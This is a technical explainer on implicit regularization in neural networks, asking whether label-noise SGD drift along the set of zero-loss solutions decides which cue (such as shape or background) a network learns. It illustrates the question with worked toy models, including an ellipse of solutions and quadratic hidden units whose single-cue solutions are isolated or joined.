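# Does drift along a set of minima explain which cue a neural network learns?

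## The question and the terms it needs

Implicit regularization is the tendency of a training algorithm to end at some solutions rather than others when many fit the training data equally well. This preference comes from how the algorithm moves, rather than from the objective. For neural networks the algorithm is usually stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the network's parameters in small steps, each computed from a few randomly drawn examples. Since 2020 several groups have proved that, with the right kind of noise, the parameters keep moving after SGD has fitted the data, drifting slowly and in a consistent direction through the set of solutions that fit. The most general of these early theorems is in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021), which also reports a wide belief that SGD noise helps explain why trained networks do well on new data.

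A network can also fit the same data by relying on different features of the input, and those features determine how it behaves when the data change. It is far from obvious that a theorem about slow movement among solutions that already fit the data has any bearing on which features the network uses.

### Shape or background

A cue is a feature of the input that predicts the label on the training data. If every duck in a set of training photographs floats on water and every cow stands on grass, the animal's shape and the background are both cues, and a classifier can label every photograph correctly using either one. A network that uses shape and a network that uses background get the same training loss and the same score on new photographs from the same source, but they label a duck standing on grass differently. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) focuses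 on this contrast. It identifies a network's cue by randomizing the background, leaving the shape unchanged, and checking whether the loss goes up.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, describe the situation in a form that allows proofs. Each image (i, j) combines shape i with background j, and there are K kinds of each. The training set contains only the matching pairs (i, i), with label i, so either cue alone gives perfect training accuracy. Only the mismatched images show which cue a network uses. If the test labels all K² combinations by shape, a network that uses only shape scores 100 percent and one that uses only background scores 1/K, because its answer is correct only on the matching pairs.

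When two cues each identify the class of every training image, the training set can't show which one the network is meant to learn. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates this with a toy dataset of stars and moons in which an object's position also identifies its class. A small network trained on it learns to use position, although a person would have meant it to use shape.

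Scimeca and colleagues also prove that the shape solutions and the background solutions are disjoint subsets of everything that fits the training data, since no network can give a single duck-on-grass image two labels. This doesn't show that a barrier separates them, because disjoint sets can still be connected through other solutions. Some networks may go by shape on some mismatched images and by background on others, while still fitting the training set perfectly. Whether these mixed solutions form an unbroken chain between the two sets depends on the network's parameters and how they map to functions.

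### Loss, noise and curvature

Write θ for the list of all D parameters of a network, fᵢ(θ) for its output on training example i, and yᵢ for the label. The loss measures misfit. With squared error and n examples it is

L(θ) = (1/2n) Σᵢ (fᵢ(θ) − yᵢ)².

The gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and gradient descent steps the opposite way, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the learning rate. With infinitely small steps this becomes gradient flow, which is easier to analyse. SGD replaces the full gradient with the gradient on a random minibatch of B examples. The difference between the two gradients is minibatch noise. Physicists summarize its strength as an effective temperature, roughly proportional to η/B. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) uses "SGD noise" for everything that varies between runs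 from the same starting parameters, including the order of the data and any random cropping or flipping of images.

On a single example the gradient is (fᵢ(θ) − yᵢ)∇fᵢ(θ). Once the network fits every example exactly, fᵢ(θ) − yᵢ is zero for all of them, so the gradient and the minibatch noise both vanish and SGD stops moving. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021), by Damian, Ma and Lee, starts from this observation. Label noise keeps the parameters moving by adding a fresh random error to the label used at each step, for instance +δ or −δ with equal probability. Even at a perfect fit, the difference between output and label is then ±δ, and the parameters move by a distance of ηδ‖∇fᵢ‖. These movements average to zero, but the parameters still drift steadily because the curvature of the loss changes from place to place.

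The Hessian ∇²L(θ) describes that curvature. It is the D × D matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues give the curvature along D perpendicular directions. Their sum, the trace, is the measure of sharpness used here. At a perfect fit with squared error, the trace equals (1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇fᵢ(θ)‖², the average squared sensitivity of the network's outputs to its parameters. Under label noise, the drift lowers this average.

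For example, suppose a model with two parameters, u and v, outputs u·v·x and is trained on a single example with x = 1 and y = 1. Every pair with uv = 1 fits the example and computes the same function. The trace of the Hessian is u² + v², which is 2 at (1, 1) and 4.25 at (2, ½), so two parameter settings can differ in sharpness but compute the same function. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, grant that such rescalings may make the Hessian a poor guide to performance on new data, but reply that it still governs how SGD moves. Both points matter for cues because SGD may drift toward lower sharpness without changing the function, and therefore without changing the cue.

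### The set of solutions that fit

In the toy model the solutions form a curve. The same reasoning applies to large networks, and *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) gives the argument. Each training example imposes one equation, fᵢ(θ) = yᵢ, which typically removes one dimension from the parameter space. If any solution exists, n equations in D unknowns therefore typically leave a smooth surface of dimension D − n, though the labels may need an arbitrarily small change for this to hold. If a network has several outputs, each output on each example counts as an equation.

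VGG-16, a standard image classifier that Frankle and colleagues train, has 14.7 million parameters. The CIFAR-10 dataset has 50,000 training images in ten classes, which give at most half a million equations. By this count, more than fourteen million dimensions are left over. Cooper also shows that where the equations are independent, the Hessian has n positive eigenvalues and D − n zeros. Close to the surface, the loss is therefore shaped like a valley, with walls in n directions and a level floor in all the others.

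This surface is the zero-loss set. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, reaches zero only in the limit of infinitely large outputs, so Scimeca et al. and Lubana et al. both count a network as a solution when its loss falls below a small threshold ε.

Counting equations gives the dimension of the zero-loss set but not its number of connected components. Two points belong to the same component if a path joins them without leaving the set. The toy model has two components, one branch of the curve uv = 1 where both parameters are positive and one where both are negative. Li and colleagues allow for several components in the general case, describing the solutions as a manifold "possibly with multiple connected components".

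### Two barriers

The easiest way to look for an obstacle between two trained networks A and B is to average their parameters in varying proportions and watch the loss. The straight-line barrier is

max over α between 0 and 1 of L((1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B), minus ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)).

Frankle and colleagues introduced the measure for error rates, and *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) still uses it for the loss. Some papers instead subtract a weighted average of the losses at the two ends, which gives the same result when both losses are zero.

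A path from A to B need not be straight. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, look for the continuous path from A to B whose highest loss is smallest. The rise in loss on this path is the lowest barrier. The straight line is one of the candidates, so the lowest barrier can never exceed the straight-line barrier, and it may be far smaller. In the toy model, the midpoint of the straight line from (2, ½) to (½, 2) is (1.25, 1.25), where the product of the parameters is about 1.56 and the loss is about 0.16. The curve uv = 1 joins the same two points, and the loss is zero all along it. But every path from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) passes through u = 0, where the output is zero and the loss is ½, so no path between these points has a lower barrier than the straight line.

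Nobody can check every path between two solutions of a real network, so Draxler and colleagues search for a good one. They start with a chain of intermediate networks along the straight line between the solutions, then move it downhill, perpendicular to its own direction. The highest point on the resulting path is only an upper bound on the lowest barrier. Finding a flat path therefore shows that two solutions are connected to within the tolerance of the measurement, but a failed search shows very little, since the algorithm may have missed a better path. A claim that two solutions are truly disconnected needs a proof. If there are paths from A to B and from B to C, the barrier from A to C is no higher than the higher of the barriers on those two paths, so a path through a third solution can connect a pair even when a direct search fails.

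The literature uses the word "basin" loosely, according to Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*. They define it using straight lines, so two separate basins may still be connected by a curved path of low loss. A linear basin is then a group of trained models with no loss barrier on the straight line between any two of them. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, also require the loss to stay low at every weighted average of the whole group. Three models can meet the pairwise condition but fail this stricter one if the loss is low along the edges of the triangle they form but rises in the middle.

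A common source of straight-line barriers is the numbering of hidden units, which is unrelated to cues. Renumbering a network's hidden units changes its parameters but not its function, yet loss can be high along the straight line between the original and the renumbered copy. Researchers who want to compare functions therefore often match the two networks' units before interpolating.

### Three senses of "separated"

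When someone reports that a shape solution and a background solution are separated, the claim may mean any of three things.

Separation may mean that no zero-loss path connects the two solutions, so they lie on different components of the zero-loss set. For example, *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) studies a network with n hidden units that learns to imitate another network of the same size, and finds exactly n! isolated minima, one for each ordering of the units. With extra units, there are infinitely many minima, which form a manifold. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) proves that extra width can turn the copies of a minimal solution into one connected manifold, but it also cites a construction with a finite dataset in which a wide network keeps isolated minima. Extra width alone therefore does not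 guarantee that the minima are connected. If no zero-loss path exists, drift along the zero-loss set cannot carry a network from one cue to the other, however long it continues.

The claim may instead mean that a zero-loss path exists but is curved. The straight-line barrier can then be large while the lowest barrier is zero. A curved path doesn't prevent drift, because drift follows the set of minima around its bends. Drift from one cue to the other depends on whether sharpness falls along the path between them, and in which direction.

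The path may instead be flat in loss while the curvature rises along it. Di Carlo and colleagues illustrate the effect with a particle that jitters at temperature T in the landscape V(x, y) = ½g(y)x². The loss is zero all along the line x = 0, and g(y) sets how steep the walls are at each point of the line. Jitter keeps moving the particle a little way up the walls, and the same displacement raises the loss more where the walls are steeper. The average force along the line is therefore proportional to −T·g′(y)/g(y) and pushes the particle away from the steep stretch. A hump in g thus acts as an entropic barrier, because noise pushes the parameters back toward the end they came from even though the loss is flat. Without noise the force disappears, but more noise does not help the particle cross, at least in this toy landscape, because the barrier grows in proportion to T.

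This third kind of separation is the awkward one for the drift theorems. The solutions lie in the same component, so the geometry allows a network to move between them, but the drift opposes that movement. A network that arrives near either the shape end or the background end stays there. The theorem explains why it stays, but not why it arrived at that end.

### The question, stated exactly

The theorem of Li and colleagues concerns a smooth manifold Γ of minimizers and a neighbourhood U of Γ from which gradient flow always leads onto Γ. If training starts inside U and the limiting motion never leaves U, then as the learning rate η shrinks to zero, the position of SGD after a number of steps proportional to 1/η² follows an equation of motion on Γ. For label noise, this motion descends the trace of the Hessian.

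The theorem takes the starting neighbourhood as given, and a continuous motion on Γ stays on one component. At small learning rates, according to the paper, noise should take a number of steps exponential in 1/η to move the parameters into another basin, which is far beyond the theorem's horizon.

A theorem of this form describes movement within one component, near convergence, so drift can determine which cue a network learns only if the component that training reaches contains solutions for both cues, and sharpness falls along a route from one to the other. If either condition fails, something else determined the cue, most likely earlier in training, while the loss was still high and the theorem did not yet apply.

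## Label noise in a sparse linear model: drift that does select features

A linear predictor with far more input features than training examples, where the label depends on only a few features, meets both conditions for drift to determine which cue is learned. Gradient descent from a large initialization fits the training data by spreading small weights over many features, including irrelevant ones. SGD with label noise, from the same initialization, ends up using the few features that the label depends on. Li and colleagues prove this as the main application of their general theorem.

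### The theorem and its conditions

The mathematics comes from a probability theory paper, *Solutions of a Stochastic Differential Equation Forced Onto a Manifold* (Katzenberger, 1991), which studies random processes pulled toward a surface of resting points. In the limit of an infinitely strong pull, such a process stays on the surface, but noise still moves it along the surface. SGD with a small learning rate η fits this description. When time is measured in units of 1/η² steps, the gradient pulls the parameters toward the zero-loss set with a strength proportional to 1/η, while the strength of the noise stays fixed.

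Li and colleagues extend the result to SGD under two assumptions about the loss. The minimizers must form a smooth surface Γ, and the Hessian must have the same rank M at every point of it. In the valley picture, the walls rise in M directions everywhere, so no wall flattens out and no two floors cross. Even tiny models can break these assumptions. If the toy model with output u·v·x has to fit the label 0 instead of 1, its solutions are the two lines u = 0 and v = 0. The lines cross at the origin, where the loss has no curvature, so the theorem does not cover that point.

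The other assumption is that Γ has an open neighbourhood U from which gradient flow always ends on Γ. Write Φ(x) for the point where gradient flow from x ends. Moving x along its own gradient-flow path doesn't change Φ(x), because the path still leads to the same place. Only the noise changes it. Tracking Φ(x) instead of x therefore removes the fast motion down the walls and leaves the slow motion along the floor, which in the limit obeys

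dY = ∂Φ(Y) σ(Y) dW + ½ ∂²Φ(Y)[Σ(Y)] dt.

Here W is Brownian motion, σ describes the noise in the gradient, Σ = σσᵀ is its covariance, and ∂Φ and ∂²Φ are the first and second derivatives of Φ. The first term is random movement from the part of the noise that points along Γ, and the second is a steady drift. Katzenberger's theorem does not specify the derivatives of Φ. Li and colleagues derive them in terms of the loss, which makes it possible to calculate with the equation.

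The theorem assumes that SGD starts at a point x(0) in U, and that the equation has a solution Y for all times that begins at Φ(x(0)) and, with probability 1, never leaves U. Then for any fixed time T, the position of SGD after T/η² steps converges in distribution to Y(T) as η shrinks to zero. If Y might leave U, a weaker version holds up to the moment Y exits a chosen bounded region.

This statement is a limit, so it doesn't specify how small η must be for the approximation to be good. The drift begins at Φ(x(0)), the point that gradient flow reaches from x(0). Reaching the set of minima takes on the order of 1/η steps and the drift takes on the order of 1/η², so training has settled on a component of that set before the drift moves the parameters noticeably.

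Li and colleagues chose small learning rates to look for a benefit that SGD could obtain within a single basin. They write that a low learning rate "presumably" prevents jumps between basins. This claim assumes an exponential waiting time for such jumps, which they take from earlier work on escape times and do not prove for neural networks.

### How label noise produces a drift

A short calculation gives the label-noise drift. Near a point on the valley floor, the loss is about ½h(s)z², where s is position along the floor, z is displacement up one wall, and h(s) is the wall's curvature.

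At a perfect fit, label errors of ±δ move the parameters by ±ηδ∇fᵢ. With squared error, the Hessian at a perfect fit is the average of ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ over the examples. The random kick in the direction z therefore has variance η²δ²h. Meanwhile the gradient pulls z back toward the floor, so each step has the form

z ← (1 − ηh)z + kick.

After roughly 1/(ηh) steps, the kicks and the pull balance. The variance V of z then satisfies V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²δ²h, which gives V = ηδ²/(2 − ηh), or about ηδ²/2 when η is small. This approximate value does not depend on the curvature h, because the pull and the variance of the kicks are both proportional to h.

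These fluctuations average to zero, yet they have a lasting effect along the floor. The slope of ½h(s)z² in the direction s is ½h′(s)z², which depends on z² and so doesn't average out. Replacing z² by its mean gives an average slope of ½h′(s)·ηδ²/2 = ηδ²h′(s)/4. One gradient step multiplies this by −η. Adding up the M walls, whose curvatures sum to the trace of the Hessian, gives

average movement along Γ per step = −(η²δ²/4) ∇_Γ tr ∇²L,

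where ∇_Γ is the gradient taken only in directions along Γ. Li and colleagues' general equation reduces to the same expression for label noise. Their proof also covers walls that turn as well as steepen, which this calculation leaves out.

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) first found this drift, over a shorter stretch of training, in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*. (An Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process is the balance of random kicks and a restoring pull described above.) They start SGD within a distance η^0.5 of a perfect fit and run it for η^−1.6 steps. If sharpness has a slope along the zero-loss set at that fit, SGD almost certainly moves a distance of at least order η^0.4 away from it, and sharpness falls by an amount of the same order. Otherwise, SGD almost certainly stays within η^0.44 of the fit.

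SGD drifts at a speed of order η², so over that window of η^−1.6 steps it covers a distance of order η^0.4. At η = 0.01 the window is about 1,600 steps long and η^0.4 is about 0.16. As η shrinks, the window gets longer but the distance goes to zero. A result of this kind can therefore show which way SGD leaves a given solution but not where a long run ends, which is what matters for a change of cue. Damian, Ma and Lee joined many local windows into a longer guarantee. Li and colleagues used a horizon of η^−2 steps, the scale at which the distance approaches neither zero nor infinity as η shrinks.

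Blanc and colleagues also ran small experiments in which the slow phase is visible and drift changes the function a network computes, not just its parameters. They trained two-layer networks with one input and one output on 12 points. Without label noise, the fitted curves passed through every point but differed from one random start to the next, whereas label noise led different starts to similar, simple curves, close to straight lines between neighbouring points. In one pair of runs, training without label noise stopped at a curve of length about 5.2. The run with label noise first fitted the data, then over a much longer period shortened its curve to about 4.3.

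### Downhill only

Label noise pushes the parameters only in directions that raise the loss, never along the set of minima Γ, so the random term in the limiting equation vanishes and the parameters follow a deterministic path. Along this path, the trace of the Hessian, which measures sharpness, changes at the rate −(δ²/4)‖∇_Γ tr ∇²L‖². This rate is never positive, so sharpness never increases, and the parameters stop moving where the gradient of the trace along Γ is zero.

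The drift therefore may not determine which cue the network learns, even when the zero-loss set is connected. If a ridge of higher sharpness lies between a shape solution and a background solution, the limiting path can't cross it, and the cue depends on which side of the ridge gradient flow lands on.

Label noise produces descent in the trace of the Hessian, but SGD with other kinds of noise need not. Li and colleagues show that when the noise is equally strong in all directions, the parameters wander randomly along Γ, with a drift toward smaller values of the product of the nonzero curvatures. This random movement can carry them over a ridge of sharpness. They also adapt an example from one of Damian, Ma and Lee's experiments, in which the minimizers form a circle and the noise is designed to vary around it. The parameters circulate at constant speed forever, and this motion doesn't steadily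 lower any quantity.

Most real networks train without label noise, so it is unclear how far this result applies to them. Blanc and colleagues point out that training with label noise is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a dataset that contains every example twice, once with the label y + δ and once with y − δ. No model can fit both copies, so the minibatch noise never dies out. They hope for a similar theorem on any dataset that is hard enough to fit, where individual updates stay large for long enough. The conjecture is reasonable, but their experiments also show that when the loss falls to zero quickly, training stops while the network still depends on its starting point.

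### Recovering a sparse rule

In the sparse linear model, drift selects which features the model uses. Each training input zᵢ is a list of d independent numbers, either ±1 with equal probability or normally distributed. The label is yᵢ = zᵢ·w*, where w* is an unknown list of d weights, only k of which are nonzero. When the number of examples n is smaller than d, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training data, and most of them predict badly on new inputs.

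The model stores each weight as a difference of squares, wⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ², so it has 2d parameters. If the parameters were the weights themselves, the gradient of the output would be zᵢ, and the trace of the Hessian would be the same at every solution, so there would be no drift. Blanc and colleagues report that the effect is also absent, both in theory and in practice, in networks with a single layer of trainable weights.

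With the squares, the trace at a perfect fit is

(4/n) Σⱼ (Σᵢ zᵢⱼ²)(uⱼ² + vⱼ²),

which for ±1 inputs is just 4 Σⱼ (uⱼ² + vⱼ²). For a given weight wⱼ, the smallest possible value of uⱼ² + vⱼ² is |wⱼ|, and it occurs when either uⱼ or vⱼ is zero. Minimizing sharpness among the solutions therefore means minimizing Σⱼ|wⱼ| among all weight vectors that fit the data. Statisticians know this problem well. With random inputs, its answer is exactly the sparse vector w* once n exceeds a constant times k ln d, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially in n. For normally distributed inputs the sum carries slightly different weights for different features, and Li and colleagues show that the same conclusion holds.

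They prove that for almost every starting point and any desired accuracy, there are a time T and a threshold η₀ such that label-noise SGD with any fixed learning rate η below η₀ comes within that accuracy of the sparse solution after T/η² steps. The number of examples needed is of order k ln d. The theorem doesn't bound T, so it doesn't show how long training takes.

Gradient descent does much worse from a large starting point. When uⱼ and vⱼ both start at a very large value α, the output starts at zero but is so sensitive to the parameters that tiny changes are enough to fit the data. The model then behaves as if it were linear in its parameters, which is called the kernel regime. Li and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed inputs, gradient descent on this linearized model has an expected squared error of at least (1 − n/d)‖w*‖², for any learning rates and any number of steps.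 This is because the learned weights can only be combinations of the n training inputs, and n random directions in d dimensions capture on average a fraction n/d of ‖w*‖².

For example, let d = 10,000 and k = 10. With 1,000 examples, gradient descent in the kernel regime has at least 90 percent of the error of a model that always predicts zero. By comparison, k ln d is about 92. The theorem leaves its constant unspecified, so 92 examples may not be enough, but the gap widens quickly as d grows.

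The starting point matters for gradient descent because, as earlier work on this model had shown, small initial weights also lead it to sparse weights. Label noise removes this dependence. It moves a network that has already fitted the data with the wrong features to the right ones, at zero loss.

### Why no start is in the wrong place

The shape of the solution set explains why this works from almost every starting point, even though the drift only moves downhill and never jumps.

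In this model, the gradient with respect to each parameter uⱼ or vⱼ is proportional to that parameter, so each SGD step multiplies the parameter by a factor close to 1. A parameter therefore keeps its sign as long as the steps are small, and a parameter at exactly zero stays there. For this reason, Li and colleagues leave out all points with a zero coordinate. This splits the solution set into 2^(2d) separate pieces, one for each pattern of signs, and SGD stays in the piece where it starts.

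But the output depends only on the squares of the parameters, so flipping a sign changes neither the function nor the sharpness. Every piece is therefore a mirror image of the one in which all the parameters are positive. In that piece, we can use aⱼ = uⱼ² and bⱼ = vⱼ² as coordinates. Fitting the data imposes n linear equations on a and b, and the positive solutions of linear equations form a convex set, so the piece is connected. Sharpness is also linear in a and b. Every local minimum of a linear function on a convex set is a global minimum, so the drift can't get trapped at a local minimum with higher sharpness. The sparse solution, up to signs, lies on the edge of every piece.

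The main technical difficulty is that the sparse solution has many zero coordinates, so it lies on the edge, just outside the region where the theorem applies. Li and colleagues show that the product uⱼvⱼ stays constant during gradient flow and shrinks exponentially during the drift. For ±1 inputs, it is multiplied by exp(−4η²δ²t) after t steps. The product never reaches zero in finite time, so the limiting path approaches the edge without touching it and satisfies the condition that it never leaves U.

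The edge also contains false stopping points, where a feature that should have weight has none. A coordinate that reaches zero stays there, so the drift could get stuck at such a point. Li and colleagues rule this out with a function that increases along the drift near any false stopping point but equals minus infinity at the point itself. The path can't converge to that point, because the function would have to fall to minus infinity while it was increasing.

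The theorem does not, though, cover the choice between two cues that both predict the label perfectly. Its features are independent, so with enough examples no other feature predicts the label as well as the true ones do. In the duck and cow photographs, shape and background each predict every training label, so applying the drift to them needs a separate calculation.

### Two cues on an ellipse

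The smallest such model has two parameters. What follows is this reference's own calculation, using the drift formula above. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let there be two cues, x₁ = y and x₂ = 2y, so that both predict the label perfectly and the second has twice the size. The model outputs

f = u₁²x₁ + u₂²x₂.

The model fits the data when u₁² + 2u₂² = 1, which is an ellipse. The ellipse is smooth and connected, the Hessian has rank 1 everywhere on it, and gradient flow reaches it from every starting point except the origin, so all the conditions of the theorem hold.

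The share of the output that comes from cue 2 is p = 2u₂². The trace of the Hessian is 4u₁² + 16u₂², which equals 4 + 4p on the ellipse. It rises linearly from 4 when the model uses only cue 1 to 8 when it uses only cue 2.

Training starts at u₁ = u₂ = 0.1. Under gradient flow, u₂ grows at twice the relative rate of u₁ because its cue is twice as large, so u₂/0.1 = (u₁/0.1)² throughout. Substituting this into the equation of the ellipse gives 200u₁⁴ + u₁² = 1, so u₁² ≈ 0.068 and p ≈ 0.93, which means the model relies 93 percent on cue 2. Without label noise, training stops here because the error is zero at every point of the ellipse.

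With label noise, the drift formula gives

dp/dt = −8η²δ² p(1 − p)/(1 + p),

where t counts steps. Integrating from p₀ down to p, the number of steps is [ln(p₀/p) + 2 ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]/(8η²δ²). To see what the change means for behaviour, give the model an input on which the cues disagree, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −2. Its output is 1 − 2p, which is positive if cue 1 prevails and negative if cue 2 does.

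| Share of cue 2 | Trace of the Hessian | Output when the cues disagree | Steps, in units of 1/(η²δ²) | Steps for η = 0.01, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 7.7 | −0.86 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 0 | 0.58 | 23,000 |
| 10% | 4.4 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 37,000 |
| 1% | 4.0 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 49,000 |

At the same learning rate, gradient flow brings the output to within 1 percent of the label in about 110 steps. The drift then takes about 23,000 steps to reverse the model's answer on the conflicting input. Throughout that time the model still fits the training data, apart from small fluctuations, so the training loss does not reveal the change.

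The time also depends on how heavily the model relies on cue 2 after the early phase. If the starting values are ten times smaller, u₁ = u₂ = 0.01, gradient flow ends at about 99.3 percent cue 2, and the drift takes 1.50/(η²δ²) steps to reduce this to 10 percent. If u₁ starts at exactly zero, neither gradient flow nor label noise changes it, so the model keeps using cue 2 forever. This start belongs to the negligible set that the sparse theorem also has to exclude.

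The drift arrives at cue 1 because cue 1 is smaller. A model that uses only a cue of size a needs a squared parameter of 1/a and has a trace of 4a, so the drift moves toward the smaller cue, while gradient flow from an equal start favours the larger. Minimising the plain sum of the weights would instead favour cue 2, which needs a weight of only ½, while cue 1 needs a weight of 1. If both cues have the same size, sharpness is constant across the set of solutions, so there is no drift and the cue depends entirely on where gradient flow landed. The drift does not depend on which cue a person meant the model to learn. If cue 2 were the shape and cue 1 the background, label noise would turn a model that uses shape into one that uses background.

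The form of the model matters as much as the size of the cues. If the squares are replaced by cubes and both cues have the same size, the model is f = u₁³x₁ + u₂³x₂ with x₁ = x₂ = y. The solutions form one connected curve, u₁³ + u₂³ = 1, and the trace is 9(u₁⁴ + u₂⁴). The trace is 9 at either single-cue solution but only about 7.1 where each cue supplies half the output. If gradient flow ends where both parameters are positive, the drift therefore leads to an equal mixture instead of a sparse solution. If it ends where u₁ is slightly negative, the drift raises u₁ toward zero and stalls there, because every update to u₁ is proportional to u₁². The model then uses cue 2 alone. Similarly, if u₂ is slightly negative, the model ends up using cue 1 alone. The signs of the parameters at the start of the drift therefore determine which cue the model uses on this curve.

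## One hidden unit or two: when solutions for different cues become disconnected

On the ellipse, a continuous curve of solutions connects the solution that uses one cue to the solution that uses the other, so label noise can move a fitted model between them. In a different model, also with two parameters and two cues, the solutions are isolated points separated by barriers, and adding one hidden unit connects them. The results for both models below are this reference's own calculations.

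### Four isolated solutions

Suppose there are two classes. In class 0 both cues are absent, so the input is x = (0, 0) and the label is y = 0. In class 1 both cues are present with random signs, so x = (s₁, s₂) and y = 1, where s₁ and s₂ are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. For example, the cues could be two marks that appear in every image of class 1, each either bright or dark. The presence of either mark identifies the class.

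A single hidden unit with a quadratic activation computes

f(x) = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)².

It outputs 0 on class 0 whatever the weights are, so only class 1 constrains them. There the output is w₁² + w₂² + 2s₁s₂w₁w₂, and the product s₁s₂ is +1 half the time and −1 the other half. Averaged over class 1, the loss is

L = ½[(w₁² + w₂² − 1)² + 4w₁²w₂²].

Both terms are squares, so the loss is zero only when w₁² + w₂² = 1 and one of the weights is zero. That leaves four points: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The model computes x₁² at the first two points, using only cue 1, and x₂² at the other two, using only cue 2. All four solutions give the same outputs on the training data, but on an input that contains only cue 1, such as x = (1, 0), the first pair outputs 1 and the second pair outputs 0.

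A change of variables makes the barriers easy to see. Let a = w₁ + w₂ and b = w₁ − w₂. The output on class 1 is a² when the two signs agree and b² when they differ, so

L = ¼[(a² − 1)² + (b² − 1)²].

The solution (1, 0) has a = 1 and b = 1, while (0, 1) has a = 1 and b = −1. Any continuous path between them must cross b = 0, where the loss is at least ¼. The loss reaches this minimum at a = 1, which is the point (½, ½). This point and its mirror images at (±½, ±½) are saddles with the same loss. The straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) passes through the saddle at (½, ½), so here the straight-line barrier and the lowest barrier are both ¼. A model with both weights at zero, which has learned nothing, has a loss of ½.

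### Drift without a change of cue

Li and colleagues' assumptions hold trivially here, because four isolated points form a manifold of dimension zero and the Hessian has rank 2 at each point. But the parameters have no direction in which to drift, so the theorem implies that a model at (1, 0) stays there. It doesn't explain why training ended there and not at (0, 1). Sharpness doesn't explain this either, because the trace of the Hessian is 8 at all four points.

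The solutions for the two cues stay disconnected even when the model has a spare parameter. Making the output weight trainable, so that f(x) = u(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)², adds one, and each of the four points becomes a curve. For cue 1 the curves are w₁ = ±1/√u with w₂ = 0, and for cue 2 the roles of the weights are reversed. The trace now varies along each curve, as 1/u² + 8u, and is smallest near u = 0.63. If training starts at u = 1 and w₁ = 1, label noise therefore moves the model to u ≈ 0.63 and w₁ ≈ 1.26, and the trace falls from 9 to about 7.6. The model computes x₁² throughout this drift. It doesn't switch to cue 2 because the curves for the two cues never meet, and any path between them still has to cross a barrier of ¼.

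### The cue is fixed at the start

With the output weight fixed at 1 again, gradient flow treats a and b separately:

da/dt = 2a(1 − a²), db/dt = 2b(1 − b²).

Neither a nor b can change sign, and each ends at +1 or −1. The model learns cue 1 if a and b have the same sign, and cue 2 if they have opposite signs. Since ab = w₁² − w₂², the model learns whichever cue has the starting weight that is larger in absolute value. If both starting weights are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, the model learns each cue with probability one half.

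The equations for the weights themselves show how a small lead grows:

dw₁/dt = 2w₁(1 − w₁² − 3w₂²), dw₂/dt = 2w₂(1 − w₂² − 3w₁²).

While both weights are small, they grow at the same relative rate, so their ratio barely changes. Once they are larger, each slows the other's growth three times as strongly as its own. From a start of (0.10, 0.09), the weights reach about (0.61, 0.37) at time 1.6. The loss is then 0.22, close to the height of the saddle, and the model is still using both cues. By time 3 the weights are about (0.985, 0.015) and the loss is below 0.001. The difference of 0.01 between the starting weights determines which cue the model learns while the loss is still high.

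Minibatch noise doesn't change the outcome. A training example whose signs agree multiplies a by 1 + 4η(1 − a²) and leaves b unchanged, while an example whose signs differ multiplies b by 1 + 4η(1 − b²) and leaves a unchanged. For a small learning rate η these factors are positive, so a and b keep their signs under SGD as well. Label noise of ±δ replaces the 1 inside the bracket with 1 ± δ, and the factor stays positive. In this model, label noise therefore can't change which cue the network learns, however long training runs. Noise added directly to the weights could eventually carry them over the saddle.

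Now let cue 2 be larger, so that x = (s₁, cs₂) in class 1, with c > 1. The solutions for cue 2 move to w₂ = ±1/c, and the barrier stays at ¼. From small weights, w₁ still grows like e^(2t), but w₂ grows like e^(2c²t), so its growth rate is four times as high when c = 2. In a numerical solution with c = 2 and w₁ starting at 0.1, the model learns cue 1 only if |w₂| starts below about 0.001. If both starting weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the model learns cue 1 in about 2 percent of runs.

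The network therefore nearly always learns the larger cue, as it did under gradient flow on the ellipse. Label noise later reversed that choice on the ellipse, but it can't do so here. Sharpness wouldn't favor a reversal either, since the trace is 4(1 + c²) at every solution for either cue.

### A second unit joins the solutions

Return to cues of equal size and add a second quadratic unit with its own weights v₁ and v₂:

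f(x) = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)² + (v₁x₁ + v₂x₂)².

With w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 0), the second unit is idle and the model uses only cue 1. Now set w = (cos t, 0) and v = (0, sin t), and let t go from 0° to 90°. The first unit reads cue 1, the second reads cue 2, and the output is

f(x) = cos²t · x₁² + sin²t · x₂².

On class 1 this is always cos²t + sin²t = 1. The loss is zero along the whole path, so the barrier of ¼ is gone. The path ends with a model that uses only cue 2.

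The same change of variables explains why. Let A = (w₁ + w₂, v₁ + v₂) and B = (w₁ − w₂, v₁ − v₂), so that each has one coordinate per hidden unit. The loss is ¼[(|A|² − 1)² + (|B|² − 1)²], as before, except that A and B are now vectors. With one unit, A has to be +1 or −1, and it can't move from one to the other without passing through zero. With two units, A and B can each move independently around a circle of radius 1, so the solutions form a single connected surface, a torus. The share of the output that comes from cue 1 is cos²(θ/2), where θ is the angle between A and B.

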